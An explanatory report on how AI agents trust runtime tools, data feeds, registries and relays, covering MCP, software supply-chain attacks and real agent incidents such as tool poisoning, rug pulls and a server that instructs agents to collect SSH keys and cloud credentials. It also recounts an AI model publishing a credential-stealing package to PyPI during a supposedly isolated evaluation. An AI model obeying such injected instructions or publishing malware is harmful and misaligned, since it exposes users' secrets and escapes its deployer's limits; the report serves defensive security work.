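# Trusting the external tools and live data feeds an AI agent uses at runtime

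## What an agent relies on when it calls a tool or reads a feed

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and acting on what they return. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts agents with models that answer one question at a time, keep no lasting goals and do not act directly on outside systems. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and answers for what it does. Much of what the agent acts on comes from vendors, the outside parties that supply tools, data feeds, search indexes or hosted models. A tool is a function or service with a name, a description, an input format and underlying code, which often runs on another company's machine. A data feed supplies changing facts such as prices, news or weather.

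Developers of ordinary software choose its outside dependencies before the program ships. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, calls this a static supply chain: a finite list of components from identifiable vendors, which a developer can check in advance. An agent picks up many of its dependencies while it works. In the paper's example, an AI travel agent has to book a hotel in Berlin. It searches the web, finds a blog post about a corporate discount, then downloads and runs a code library that the post suggests. The deployer had vetted neither the blog nor the library before putting the agent into service. The deployer therefore needs some way to know that such sources are authentic and accurate, have not changed unnoticed, and come from parties with no reason to mislead.

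### How a tool call works

The model only takes in text (and sometimes images or sound) and produces text. A surrounding program, the client, connects it to tools. The client first requests a list of tools from each tool server and copies their names, descriptions and input formats into the model's context, the material the model uses to produce its next output. If the task seems to need a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and the inputs for it. The client passes these to the server, the server runs its code, and the client adds the result to the context. The model then continues, perhaps with another call.

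*Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, uses a weather service as an example. The model receives a one-line description of the tool, calls it with New York as the location, and gets back a short text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The model isn't given the server's code, and nothing in the result shows whether the temperature was read from a thermometer, copied from a forecast or made up.

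That page belongs to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard agents use to find and call outside tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation has owned it since December 2025. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in the month of its first anniversary.

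The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification dates from 28 July 2026, and Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, set 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the main change is that clients and servers no longer open a session with a handshake, and every request stands on its own. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, probed 1,000 remote servers from the official registry in October and again in November. Among those whose version they could observe, 79.7% answered only in the old protocol in October, and 72.9% in November. Most of these servers therefore lack any safeguard that exists only in the new version.

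Four other kinds of intermediary matter here:

- A registry is a public catalogue from which developers, and sometimes agents, find and install tools by name. The official MCP registry opened as a preview in September 2025 and held 49,562 records on 24 October 2026, according to Wang and colleagues.
- Retrieval means fetching documents or records at the time of a question and placing them in the model's context. Web search is a familiar form of it, and there the search vendor's ranking determines which pages the model gets to read.
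- Data vendors sell facts, such as exchange rates or company news. An agent usually reads a feed through a tool, so a price arrives in the same way as any other tool result.
- A relay (also a router or gateway) sits between the agent and the model provider and forwards requests and answers. A deployer might use one to switch between models or keep track of spending. Everything the model reads and writes passes through it.

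### One payment, step by step

A hypothetical US company owes a German supplier €50,000, and the supplier accepts dollars at the day's rate. The company's payments agent reads an exchange-rate feed, searches for notices from the supplier, calls a third-party conversion tool and reaches its model through a relay.

The client first sends the invoice, the company's instructions and the tool descriptions to the relay, which passes them on to the model. The request to the relay is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". TLS checks that the machine at the other end holds a valid certificate for its web address, and it prevents anyone along the way from reading the traffic or altering it unnoticed. This protection ends at the relay, which decrypts the request and can read all of it before sending it to the model provider over a second connection.

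The model requests the exchange rate, and the feed returns 1.10 dollars per euro. TLS again confirms the address. The client may also check the result's format against a schema, which an MCP server can publish to specify the fields a result contains and their types. Under the specification, clients "should" make this check, so it is recommended but not required. A schema that requires a number would reject the word "unavailable" but accept either 1.10 or 1.21, regardless of which rate is correct.

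Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the agent next searches for notices of a change. The search service returns the text of a page with an account number on it. The encrypted connection authenticates the search service, not the supplier. The agent has only the copy of the page that the service fetched at some earlier time.

The conversion tool then takes the invoice amount and the rate, adds $40 in transfer charges and returns $55,040. Its code runs on the vendor's server, where the deployer cannot see it. The client can check that the usual address answered, but not whether the vendor replaced the code last night.

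Finally, the model writes an order, again through the relay, to pay $55,040 to the account in the notice. A person may have to approve it. The specification recommends that someone always be able to refuse a tool call. But an approver who sees only the total and the account number has no more information about where they came from than the model had.

By default, then, the checks cover the addresses, the connections and perhaps the format. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (NSA, 2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, notes that MCP relies on this transport encryption and does not itself check the integrity of messages. It recommends adding cryptographic signatures to them. The guidance came out in May, before the current specification, but the official list of July's changes, *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), includes no message signatures. It does include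 stricter login rules, but these mostly concern whether a caller may use a server, whereas the payments agent needs to know whether to believe the server. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) likewise lists agent identity among its priorities, so that servers can recognise and trust the agents that call them.

### What a tool's description is worth

A Model Context Protocol server can attach annotations to a tool, such as a read-only label, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol overview applies the same caution to descriptions of tool behaviour in general, and acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles.

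The rule is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which servers to trust. In a March post on annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the protocol's maintainers recall that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked during the original review how a client could use an annotation it could not trust. They settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. They write that most clients treat any installed server as trusted and draw no finer distinctions.

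A client can distrust a tool's description only so far, because the model needs the description in its context to choose a tool. *Jumping the line* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that a malicious server can influence the model through its descriptions before the agent has called any of its tools. Hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description is called tool poisoning.

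A tool description that was harmless when approved can change later, because the specification allows a server's list of tools to change. A server that supports change notices should send one to clients that have asked for them, and under the July revision each list carries a hint about how long it stays fresh. Both signals come from the server whose trustworthiness is in question, and both concern only the list, so neither reveals when a vendor rewrites the code but leaves the description alone. Clients don't always check even the list for changes. According to *Your Tool Descriptions Are an Instruction Channel the Model Obeys* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, most fetch the definitions once and never compare them again. That is weak evidence for "most", but the NSA likewise says that an approved server can often change what it does or what data it reaches without a new approval,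 and that users often never learn of it.

Silent drift is a change in what a service does or returns while its name and version label stay the same. It may be an innocent side effect of maintenance. A rug pull is a deliberate, harmful change to a tool that somebody has already approved.

### Six things the deployer needs

"Can we trust this tool?" bundles together several questions that have different answers. In the payments example they come apart as follows.

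| Property | What the deployer needs | A failure in the payments example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The source is the party it claims to be | The company installs a conversion tool whose name imitates that of a well-known vendor |
| Integrity in transit | What arrives is what the source sent | The relay alters the supplier's account number in the model's answer |
| Constancy of behaviour | The service works as it did at approval | The conversion tool starts rounding totals up to the next hundred dollars, under the same version label |
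| Accuracy | The content is true | The feed returns 1.21 when the market rate is 1.10, and the company overpays by $5,500 |
| Freshness | The content is still true | The search returns an old notice with an account that the supplier has since closed |
| No reason to mislead | The vendor does not gain from a wrong answer | The conversion vendor's fee is a percentage of the total that its own tool calculates |

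TLS helps only partly with identity and integrity in transit. The imitation tool in the first row can have a valid certificate for its own web address. Server names are no more reliable, since two servers may have the same one, according to the specification. Pinning, which means accepting only an exact version of a tool, helps somewhat with constancy. It works for code the company downloads and runs itself, but much less well for code on a vendor's server.

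The July revision requires a freshness hint on lists of tools and on some stored documents, but not on the result of a tool call. The exchange rate reaches the agent as a tool call result. A vendor may attach a modification time to a result but does not have to.

Having one of these properties doesn't guarantee the others. A feed can be constant but always wrong. An honest vendor can make mistakes, and a vendor with a conflict of interest can be right nearly all the time, so testing can miss the problem. The feed might match the market on a thousand ordinary days and differ on the one payment where somebody gains from the difference.

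### False data without an instruction

Most public discussion of attacks on agents concerns prompt injection, in which a model treats text in outside content as an instruction. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security centre, gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the payments case, the supplier's notice might contain a hidden instruction to send the money elsewhere.

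Data poisoning is planting false content in a source so that the agent reaches a wrong conclusion. The content need not include instructions to the model. For example, a false exchange rate such as "1 euro = 1.21 dollars" has the same form as a true one.

A model that never took orders from outside content would end prompt injection, but the payments agent would still overpay by $5,500, because its job is to get a rate from the feed and use it. The usual filters do not help much either. The NSA recommends treating every tool output as untrusted, and suggests length checks, scans for forbidden keywords, and rules specific to the application. The false rate passes the first two. An application rule that rejects any daily move above 2% would catch 1.21 but let through 1.11, which costs the company $500 on this invoice. To do better, the deployer needs information from outside the message, such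 as a second source or the rate at which the bank actually settled.

Yang and colleagues come close to this point with what they call the man in the environment, an attacker who leaves the connection alone and exploits the agent's trust in whatever is at the other end. But their definition requires passive data to turn into active instructions, and the false exchange rate never becomes an instruction. The definition also assumes an attacker, but a feed can be faulty without one.

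The two problems can overlap. "Our bank details have changed, please use this account" is both a claim about the world and a request, and a careful human clerk would want to act on it if it were true. Teaching the model to ignore such messages would make it miss real changes of account, so the deployer has to establish whether the supplier wrote the notice.

### The evidence available

Several fields have evidence on parts of this problem. The record of software supply-chain security shows what pinning and signing have stopped in ordinary software and what they have missed. Incident reports can establish that something has gone wrong with an agent in real use, but not how often this happens. Censuses of tool registries count how many tools publishers alter after release. Audits of hosted models and relays test whether customers get the model they are paying for.

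Laboratory experiments with malicious tools measure how often agents follow a poisoned description or carry on after a harmful update, and experiments with false data measure how often they accept a wrong fact that comes with no instruction. Economic theory, market experiments and the study of contracts address whether a vendor would want to supply such a fact. Attestation is cryptographic evidence of who produced something or which code produced it, and cryptographic constructions help show what it can prove to a deployer who cannot see the vendor's machine. Tests of runtime checks show how many of the remaining errors a deployer can catch while the agent is working, and how many false alarms the checks raise.

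## The record of software supply-chain security

Most programs contain far more third-party code than code their developers wrote. A JavaScript web application might use thirty packages from npm, the language's main public registry. Those packages depend on others, so the finished program can easily contain several hundred. Each has a maintainer who can publish a new version at any time. Attackers have exploited this arrangement for years, and the controls programmers built in response are the obvious ones to try on agents' tools.

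### Four attacks

In 2018 the original author of event-stream, a popular npm package, handed it over to a volunteer who used the name right9ctrl. The volunteer had earned the author's trust with a series of useful contributions, according to CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability*. On 4 September right9ctrl released a version that depended on another package, flatmap-stream, which existed only for the attack. The harmful code arrived a month later in an update to flatmap-stream, and many projects picked it up automatically because event-stream accepted any compatible version. The code tried to steal bitcoin from users of a wallet called Copay. npm's security team heard about it on 26 November, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) puts the downloads at 8 million. The attack did not break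 npm's rule that only a package's owners can publish it, because right9ctrl was an owner.

By September 2019, intruders had broken into the network of SolarWinds, which sells a network-management product called Orion. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service. In February 2020 they began adding a backdoor to Orion as the company compiled it. When a build started, their malware replaced one source file with an altered version, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates with its own certificate, as it did every release, and as many as 18,000 customers downloaded them. The signatures were valid and correctly showed that the updates came from SolarWinds.

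XZ Utils is a compression tool found in nearly every Linux system. An account named Jia Tan began contributing small improvements in late 2021 and over about two years became a maintainer with the right to make releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor into SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers. Part of the backdoor was in the public code repository, disguised as test data. The script that activated it was only in the release archive, which few people compare with the repository. Human review failed to stop the backdoor because the reviewer was the attacker. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it at the end of March because SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

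The fourth attack, in September 2025, was a self-spreading program known as Shai-Hulud. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware searched the machine for credentials, including tokens that let anyone who holds them publish to npm without a password. It used those tokens to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages, which spread the malware to the people who installed them. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports over 500 compromised packages. A second wave in November reached 796, according to DefendEdge's *Major Web Attacks*.

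A successor, ChainDrop, appeared on 4 August 2026. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports that it infected 2,212 versions of 444 packages in under four hours. The security firm Aikido counted at least 868 packages, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*. Whether ChainDrop was larger than the November wave depends on the count used. The packages normally have a combined two billion installs a month, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). Far fewer people will have installed the infected versions, because npm had withdrawn the most popular of them by that evening.

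### What each control proves

Pinning relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. When a package manager first installs a dependency, it records the exact version and hash in a lockfile. On later installs it computes the hash again and stops if it has changed. A match proves that the file is the same one that was first installed. Projects that had locked their dependencies before the autumn of 2018 were safe from event-stream's harmful update until they refreshed the lockfile. Big companies skip pinning too. OpenAI traced one exposure to a build system that followed a movable version label instead of a pinned hash, according to Adventures in Nodeland, a blog about the JavaScript runtime Node.js.

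To sign code, a publisher computes the file's hash and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key that the publisher gives out. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the secret key signed exactly those bytes. SolarWinds itself signed the file after the intruders had tampered with it, and Jia Tan signed the XZ releases.

An old release keeps its valid signature after a newer one comes out. Someone who controls a download server can therefore offer last year's version, with its known security holes, or hide the existence of an update. The Update Framework (TUF) addresses this by dividing the signing among four roles:

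- The root role lists the keys that the other roles may use. Its own keys normally stay offline.
- The targets role signs the hash and size of each release file.
- The snapshot role signs a list of current version numbers for this metadata, so that nobody can combine pieces from different dates.
- The timestamp role signs a small file that points to the latest snapshot and expires soon, often within a day.

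The client first checks the timestamp file. It stops if it can't get an unexpired one, which exposes a server that is holding back updates. It also rejects any version number lower than one it has already seen, which blocks rollbacks. It then follows the snapshot and targets metadata to the file itself. These checks prove that the file is what the repository currently offers, but not that it is safe, since the repository also offered event-stream's bad release.

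Reproducible builds let people check whether a program was built from a given source. Several parties compile the same source with the same tools, after removing incidental differences such as build dates, and compare the hashes of the results. If the hashes match, the program came from that source, unless every builder was compromised in the same way. An independent rebuild would have exposed the file swap at SolarWinds, but Orion's source is private, so customers could not do one. Rebuilding XZ from the public repository would have produced a different hash, but rebuilding it from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

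Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a standard for provenance, a record of which repository, which commit (a saved state of the code) and which automated workflow produced a package. Sigstore is a free service that lets projects sign such records without keeping a long-lived key:

1. The build platform gives the running workflow an identity token.
2. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes and names the repository and workflow.
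3. The workflow signs the provenance record with a temporary key.
4. Sigstore enters the signature in a public transparency log.
5. At installation, the user's software can check the signature, the certificate and the log entry.

The log is append-only. Each new state includes a hash that depends on all earlier entries, so outside monitors can detect whether the log's operator has deleted or altered one. Maintainers can watch the log for releases they did not make. According to the security site Patch Day Alert, the attestation shows that a particular job produced a particular package, but not whether the job was running the code the maintainer intended.

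Attackers exploited that gap twice in 2026. In May they planted files in a build cache used by TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries. TanStack's release workflow later loaded the cache and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attackers never stole an npm token. Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026) notes that the malicious packages carried valid SLSA provenance. The security firm also says its scanner had flagged the unsafe workflows 25 days earlier, though this is a vendor's account of its own product.

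ChainDrop began in a similar way. The attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account and pushed a poisoned commit, which the project's normal release process then published. Likhith found valid provenance on the first 11 packages. The worm published the other 433 with stolen credentials, and Microsoft noted that many of its malicious versions had no matching commit in the source repository, which a provenance check can detect. But the first 11 mattered most because, by Likhith's figures, they normally have about 515 million downloads a week, nearly all of the affected packages' two billion a month. Missing provenance can still serve as a warning. When attackers used a stolen token to publish bad versions of the axios package in March 2026, it was the clearest sign of trouble.

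A software bill of materials lists a product's components, with their versions and suppliers. The producer's build tools generate the list and the customer stores it. When a package is reported compromised, the customer searches the list to see which products contain it. The US government began pushing for these lists in 2021, after SolarWinds. They help with cleanup, and lockfiles can serve the same purpose; Likhith's first advice after ChainDrop was to search them. A bill of materials is weak evidence of safety because it is the producer's own statement, and an accurate one would have included the bad release of event-stream with no sign that anything was wrong.

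### Delays, defaults and the argument over signing

InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes a series of changes that GitHub, which owns npm, made between March and July 2026. Many of them add a delay or turn a feature off. High-impact accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address. Dependabot, GitHub's updating tool, waits three days before proposing a new version. Projects can also opt for staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. That would make an attack like TanStack's harder, because a hijacked workflow could no longer publish a release on its own. According to Trent's *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (2026), PyPI, the Python registry, now freezes older releases.

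Figures on how well supply-chain defenses work are scarce, but these incidents allow a rough test of one defense, waiting before installing new releases. Outside researchers spotted the TanStack packages within about 20 minutes. The infected version of keyv, ChainDrop's most popular package, was the default download for about an hour and forty minutes. A three-day wait would have kept out both. It would not have stopped XZ, which took about five weeks to discover, event-stream, whose harmful code was out for more than seven weeks, or SolarWinds, which went undiscovered for most of a year. Waiting also depends on someone else checking the release in the meantime. TanStack acknowledged that its compromise might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware hadn't happened to break some tests.

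The change that best addresses the recent worms restricts install scripts, which are commands that a package can run on the user's machine during installation. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running these scripts unless a project had explicitly allowed them. Version 12 came out on 8 July, four weeks before ChainDrop, whose npm packages used install scripts. Anyone who had upgraded and kept the default would have received the malicious file without running it. Many evidently had not upgraded, since the worm got into hundreds of packages within hours.

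The fix has limits. ChainDrop also planted settings files in code repositories. These files could run the malware when someone opened the folder in a common code editor or started the coding agent Claude Code there, without any npm installation. An attacker can also put harmful code in the library itself, as happened with flatmap-stream, so that it runs when the program runs.

InfoQ describes the strongest protections, staged publishing and trusted publishing, as optional and unevenly adopted. Trusted publishing lets a registered workflow publish without a long-lived token.

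In the online discussion InfoQ reports, critics said that npm should instead have authors sign their packages, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. One critic had paid eight dollars for the expired email domain of a package's only author, which would have let him reset the password and ship code to about 70,000 companies. He thought a 72-hour freeze would make no difference. An author's signature would help in that case, because a password reset does not reveal the signing key. But another commenter replied that Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can publish and updates take longer, and that a compromised build system will sign malware like anything else. Past attacks mostly support this reply, since the signatures in the SolarWinds and XZ attacks were genuine.

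### What carries over to agents

Agent software has also had serious incidents, including the LiteLLM compromise and Plugin4Shell. How much the older controls could help depends on where a tool's code runs.

| Control | Tool installed by the deployer | Tool on a vendor's server | Data feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | Works as for any package | Covers the description, but not the code | Would reject every legitimate update |
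| Code signing | Shows who approved the package | Could show who sent a result | Could show who issued a figure |
| TUF | Blocks old versions and exposes withheld updates | Can't show which version is running | Its rules on expiry and version numbers could catch an old figure |
| Reproducible builds | Outsiders can compare the package with its source | Outsiders can't see the running program | Nothing to rebuild |
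| SLSA and Sigstore | Show which workflow built the package | May describe a different build from the one running | Could cover the feed's software, but not its facts |
| Bill of materials | Lists the components | Lists what the vendor declares | Could name the underlying sources |

Tools that the deployer installs on its own machines are common, and they are easier to secure than remote ones. In an August 2026 census of the official MCP registry, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 73.1% of version records declare a package and 35.9% declare a remote address, with some declaring both. For a package, the deployer can pin the version, lock the hashes of all its dependencies, wait a few days before updating and keep install scripts disabled.

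Developers of agent tools aren't always careful with their own dependencies. Kraishan's scanner flagged unpinned or unverified dependencies in 3.0% of the 14,353 servers whose source code was available, and a manual check confirmed 39 of 42 such findings. The true share is probably higher, because the scanner looked for dependencies with no version limit and may well miss servers that accept a range of versions, as event-stream did.

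Pinning an installed tool may also cover less than it appears to. If the conversion tool in the payments example ran on the company's own machine and fetched its transfer charges from the vendor, the hash would cover the program but not the charges.

With a remote tool, the deployer has no code to hash, but it can still record the tool's name, description and input format. Kraishan recommends that clients also record the server's host and tell the user if it changes. Some servers do move to another host under the same registry name. The registry doesn't help with checking descriptions, because its format has no field for tool definitions and so none of the 72,606 records contained one. A vendor could publish its source code with SLSA provenance, but the deployer would still need evidence that the server answering its calls is running that build.

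Remote tools also lack the protection of public inspection. Researchers could catch the TanStack attack in 20 minutes because npm serves everyone the same archive and anyone can open it. A remote vendor can treat one customer differently from the rest, or change its code for an hour and then revert it, without leaving a file for anyone to examine.

These controls fit data feeds worst, because the exchange rate is supposed to differ from yesterday's. TUF's freshness checks might be worth borrowing. If the vendor signed each rate together with a serial number and an expiry time, the payments agent could reject a replayed old rate, but it would still accept a false rate of 1.21 that the vendor had just signed.

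### Code and text

Kraishan thinks agent registries mainly need to catch up with package registries, which suffered some harm before learning the same lessons. He recommends versioning tool definitions, publishing a machine-readable comparison between versions, and treating a change of host as a breaking release that needs the user's consent again. The census gives this view some support. Its scanner found no hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of 14,353 servers, while about 6.8% of servers were exposed to the network without authentication, after correction for false alarms. However, pattern matching catches only obvious wording, so the absence of matches is only weak evidence against subtler tool poisoning.

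*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) argues that package controls have a basic gap because they cannot assess what a description will lead a model to do. The paper tests this with skills, which are reusable packages of written instructions, permissions and tool calls for agents. The researchers submitted 35 malicious and 10 harmless skills to a simulated registry. Checks on signatures, publishers, hashes and version numbers, plus a search for risky code patterns, admitted 52.9% of the malicious skills. These checks missed skills with valid packaging and harmful text. A language model that compared each skill's description, permissions and instructions admitted 42.9% when used alone, since it missed purely structural faults. Together, the two methods admitted 7.9%, but the model rejected two of the ten harmless skills. Neither 52.9% nor 7.9% corresponds to a whole number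 of skills out of 35, so it is safer to read them as "about half" and "under a tenth".

The same paper tests updates to skills that a registry has already accepted. Comparing publishers, versions, dependencies, permissions and tools caught all 80 malicious updates that altered one of these. Measuring the similarity of the old and new texts caught the other 20, which altered only the written instructions. At its strictest setting, this check also flagged 37 of 100 harmless rewrites. A looser setting cut that to 5 and still caught every malicious update. But those 20 updates were drastic rewrites, scoring at most 0.46 for similarity, where identical texts score 1. An attacker who changed one account number in a page of instructions would leave the score close to 1.

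The two views are compatible up to a point. If registries kept every version of a tool's definition, as Kraishan proposes, a reviewer could at least see which words had changed. A vendor's signature on the definition would also show who approved the text. But no package control judges what the text will do to a model, so someone or something else still has to. Badhe and colleagues give this job to another model, which has to read the attacker's text to judge it. They did not test attacks aimed at that model, and they warn that it may share blind spots with the agent it protects because both came from the same model family.

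## Incident reports from agents in use

Since September 2025, security researchers have reported cases in which something an agent relied on was malicious or could easily have become so. Some were attacks by criminals on real users. In others, researchers played the attacker to see what agents would do. News coverage does not always distinguish the two. Most of the researchers who reported these cases work for firms that sell security products. Other people can usually check the researchers' claims about code, but their estimates of the damage are often based on guesses.

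### An email tool that copied its users' mail

Postmark sends email on behalf of other companies' software. In September 2025 a developer in Paris published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let an agent send email through Postmark. Koi, the security firm that exposed the package, found that the developer had copied the code of Postmark's own MCP server and reused its name. Postmark said it had no connection to the package, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

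The first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every message to an address belonging to the developer. This was not visible to the model, which called the tool and received a report that the email had gone out. Only the code changed, so a client that compared the tool's description with the approved one would have found no difference.

Koi's automated scanner flagged the new version because the package's behavior had changed. The developer had uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team. That left little time for the tool to become trusted infrastructure before it became malicious, as Koi says it did. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP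 Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) covered Koi's findings before the end of September, so the backdoor ran for less than two weeks before disclosure. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies that were already installed kept forwarding their users' mail.

Koi estimates that the tool stole 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It guesses that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads are in active use, which makes 300 organisations, and that each sends 10 to 50 emails a day. The download figure is also uncertain, because the package had existed for only about two weeks and npm's counts include automated downloads. Koi names no victims, and the code shows only that the tool copied emails, not whose or how many.

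Several simple checks would have blocked or exposed the bad line of code. Pinning any of the first fifteen versions would have kept it out. Comparing the code with Postmark's own repository would have exposed it, as would an alert on outgoing email with an unexpected recipient.

### Has anyone confirmed a rug pull?

Koi calls postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull*, a security vendor's reference page, reports finding no confirmed rug pull of a production MCP deployment with named victims as of April 2026. These statements are compatible because postmark-mcp was a rug pull but has no named victims. The package also ran on its users' own machines, so they could have declined the update, which users of a remote server can't do.

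*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report from the firm Pillar Security, describes a live server of this kind that turned up in August 2026. Somebody was promoting the MCP server, called productivity-suite, through pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub as a tool for formatting and summarising text. After a client had made three tool calls, the server switched to returning instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials and other secrets. A deployer who tried the tool once or twice before approving it would have seen only the harmless version. A client that compared the instructions on every call with a saved copy of the approved ones would have caught the change.

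The operator evidently planned the switch from the start, but to the deployer it looks the same as a legitimate tool becoming harmful. Researchers have confirmed both a harmful update to an installed MCP tool and a live server designed to become malicious towards its users. There still appears to be no public record of a named organisation losing data to either, so PolicyLayer's narrow statement seems to hold.

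### Copied skills on a public registry

Attackers used the same method on a larger scale with agent skills. They copied real skills and uploaded the copies under similar names to skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, the attackers waited for the harmless copies to accumulate downloads before adding the part that stole credentials.

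Zenity (2026), an agent-security firm, announced at the Black Hat conference on 6 August that it had found dozens of malicious skills that inspecting the files alone would miss. It found them by running skills in a sealed environment and watching what they did, and it announced a free scanning service at the same time. One family of copies had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity stresses that this figure counts downloads, not victims, and a single automated build system can account for many of them. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* points out that users still have to delete the copies they installed.

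Pinning the harmless version would have protected users until they chose to update. Someone would then have had to read the changes or have a program compare them, as in the experiments by Badhe and colleagues. Checking whether the publisher's name matched the one on the original skill would have been easier and would have worked from the first day.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that gives a program one interface to many model providers, and some deployers run it as a relay. On 24 March 2026, starting at 10:39 UTC, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

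The attack seems to have begun with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that attackers had already compromised when LiteLLM's build process ran it. LiteLLM believes the attackers used Trivy to steal its publishing credentials, then uploaded the packages straight to PyPI, bypassing its normal release process. *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a public security mailing list that day, also linked the attack to Trivy.

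A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Integrity360, a security company, reports that the second version kept launching copies of itself until it crashed a machine at the firm FutureSearch, whose staff investigated. The attackers then used bots to flood the GitHub thread where people were discussing the problem, and closed the thread from a maintainer's hijacked account.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, which would mean they were gone by 11:20. Integrity360 reports that FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48 and that PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM worked with PyPI on the removal and was closer to events, but its own advice to users covers installations up to 16:00. That longer window is the safer one for a deployer checking whether it was hit.

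The amount of damage is also uncertain. In August 2026 the security firm CloudSEK published figures on secrets stolen in the wider campaign. Corgea, another security vendor, says they prove that the attackers had collected far more than many teams assumed, but not that every organisation in the data had installed LiteLLM or that anyone had successfully used every stolen credential.

Pinning dependency versions protected users in this case. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs, pins each dependency, and people who ran it were unaffected. The people at risk had installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or used an agent framework or MCP server that installed it that way. Waiting a few days before updating would also have protected them. The malicious code never entered LiteLLM's public repository, so comparing the package with its source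 would have revealed it. LiteLLM later made that comparison for its earlier releases and reported no sign of compromise in the last 20, a result that the firm Veria Labs independently reviewed.

In September 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reported an intrusion at a software company. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, summarises it without naming the company. An attacker took over a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a poisoned PyPI package. Once installed, the package stole access tokens and source code. The attacker then released the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories. An allowlist of approved packages would probably have blocked the installation, however convincing the recommendation was.

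### Instructions that pointed to unclaimed names

Many software companies now publish a file called llms.txt on their websites, which tells AI agents where to find documentation and how to install products. An Israeli startup examined these files on 6,214 sites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 of the sites, about one in fifty, the file referred to a software package or domain name that nobody had registered. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that the researchers registered a handful of these names and put up packages that did nothing except contact the researchers' server when a machine ran them. The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups.

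The researchers also recorded which program had started each installation, and found coding agents including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. This helps distinguish agents from security companies' scanners, which automatically run new packages to inspect them and could produce the same signal. For example, in an accident at Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for a Python package that did not exist during a security evaluation that should have been isolated from the internet. The model wrote the package, with code to steal credentials, and published it on PyPI. Trent recounts that 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, ran it in about an hour.

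In the llms.txt study, some of the names in the files were wrong or out of date, although nobody had tampered with the files and the companies that published them did not mean to mislead anyone. The agents fetched genuine files from the companies' sites, over connections that TLS would have protected, and installed whatever was at the addresses the files gave. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said, "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them," and added that the people supervising the agents don't either.

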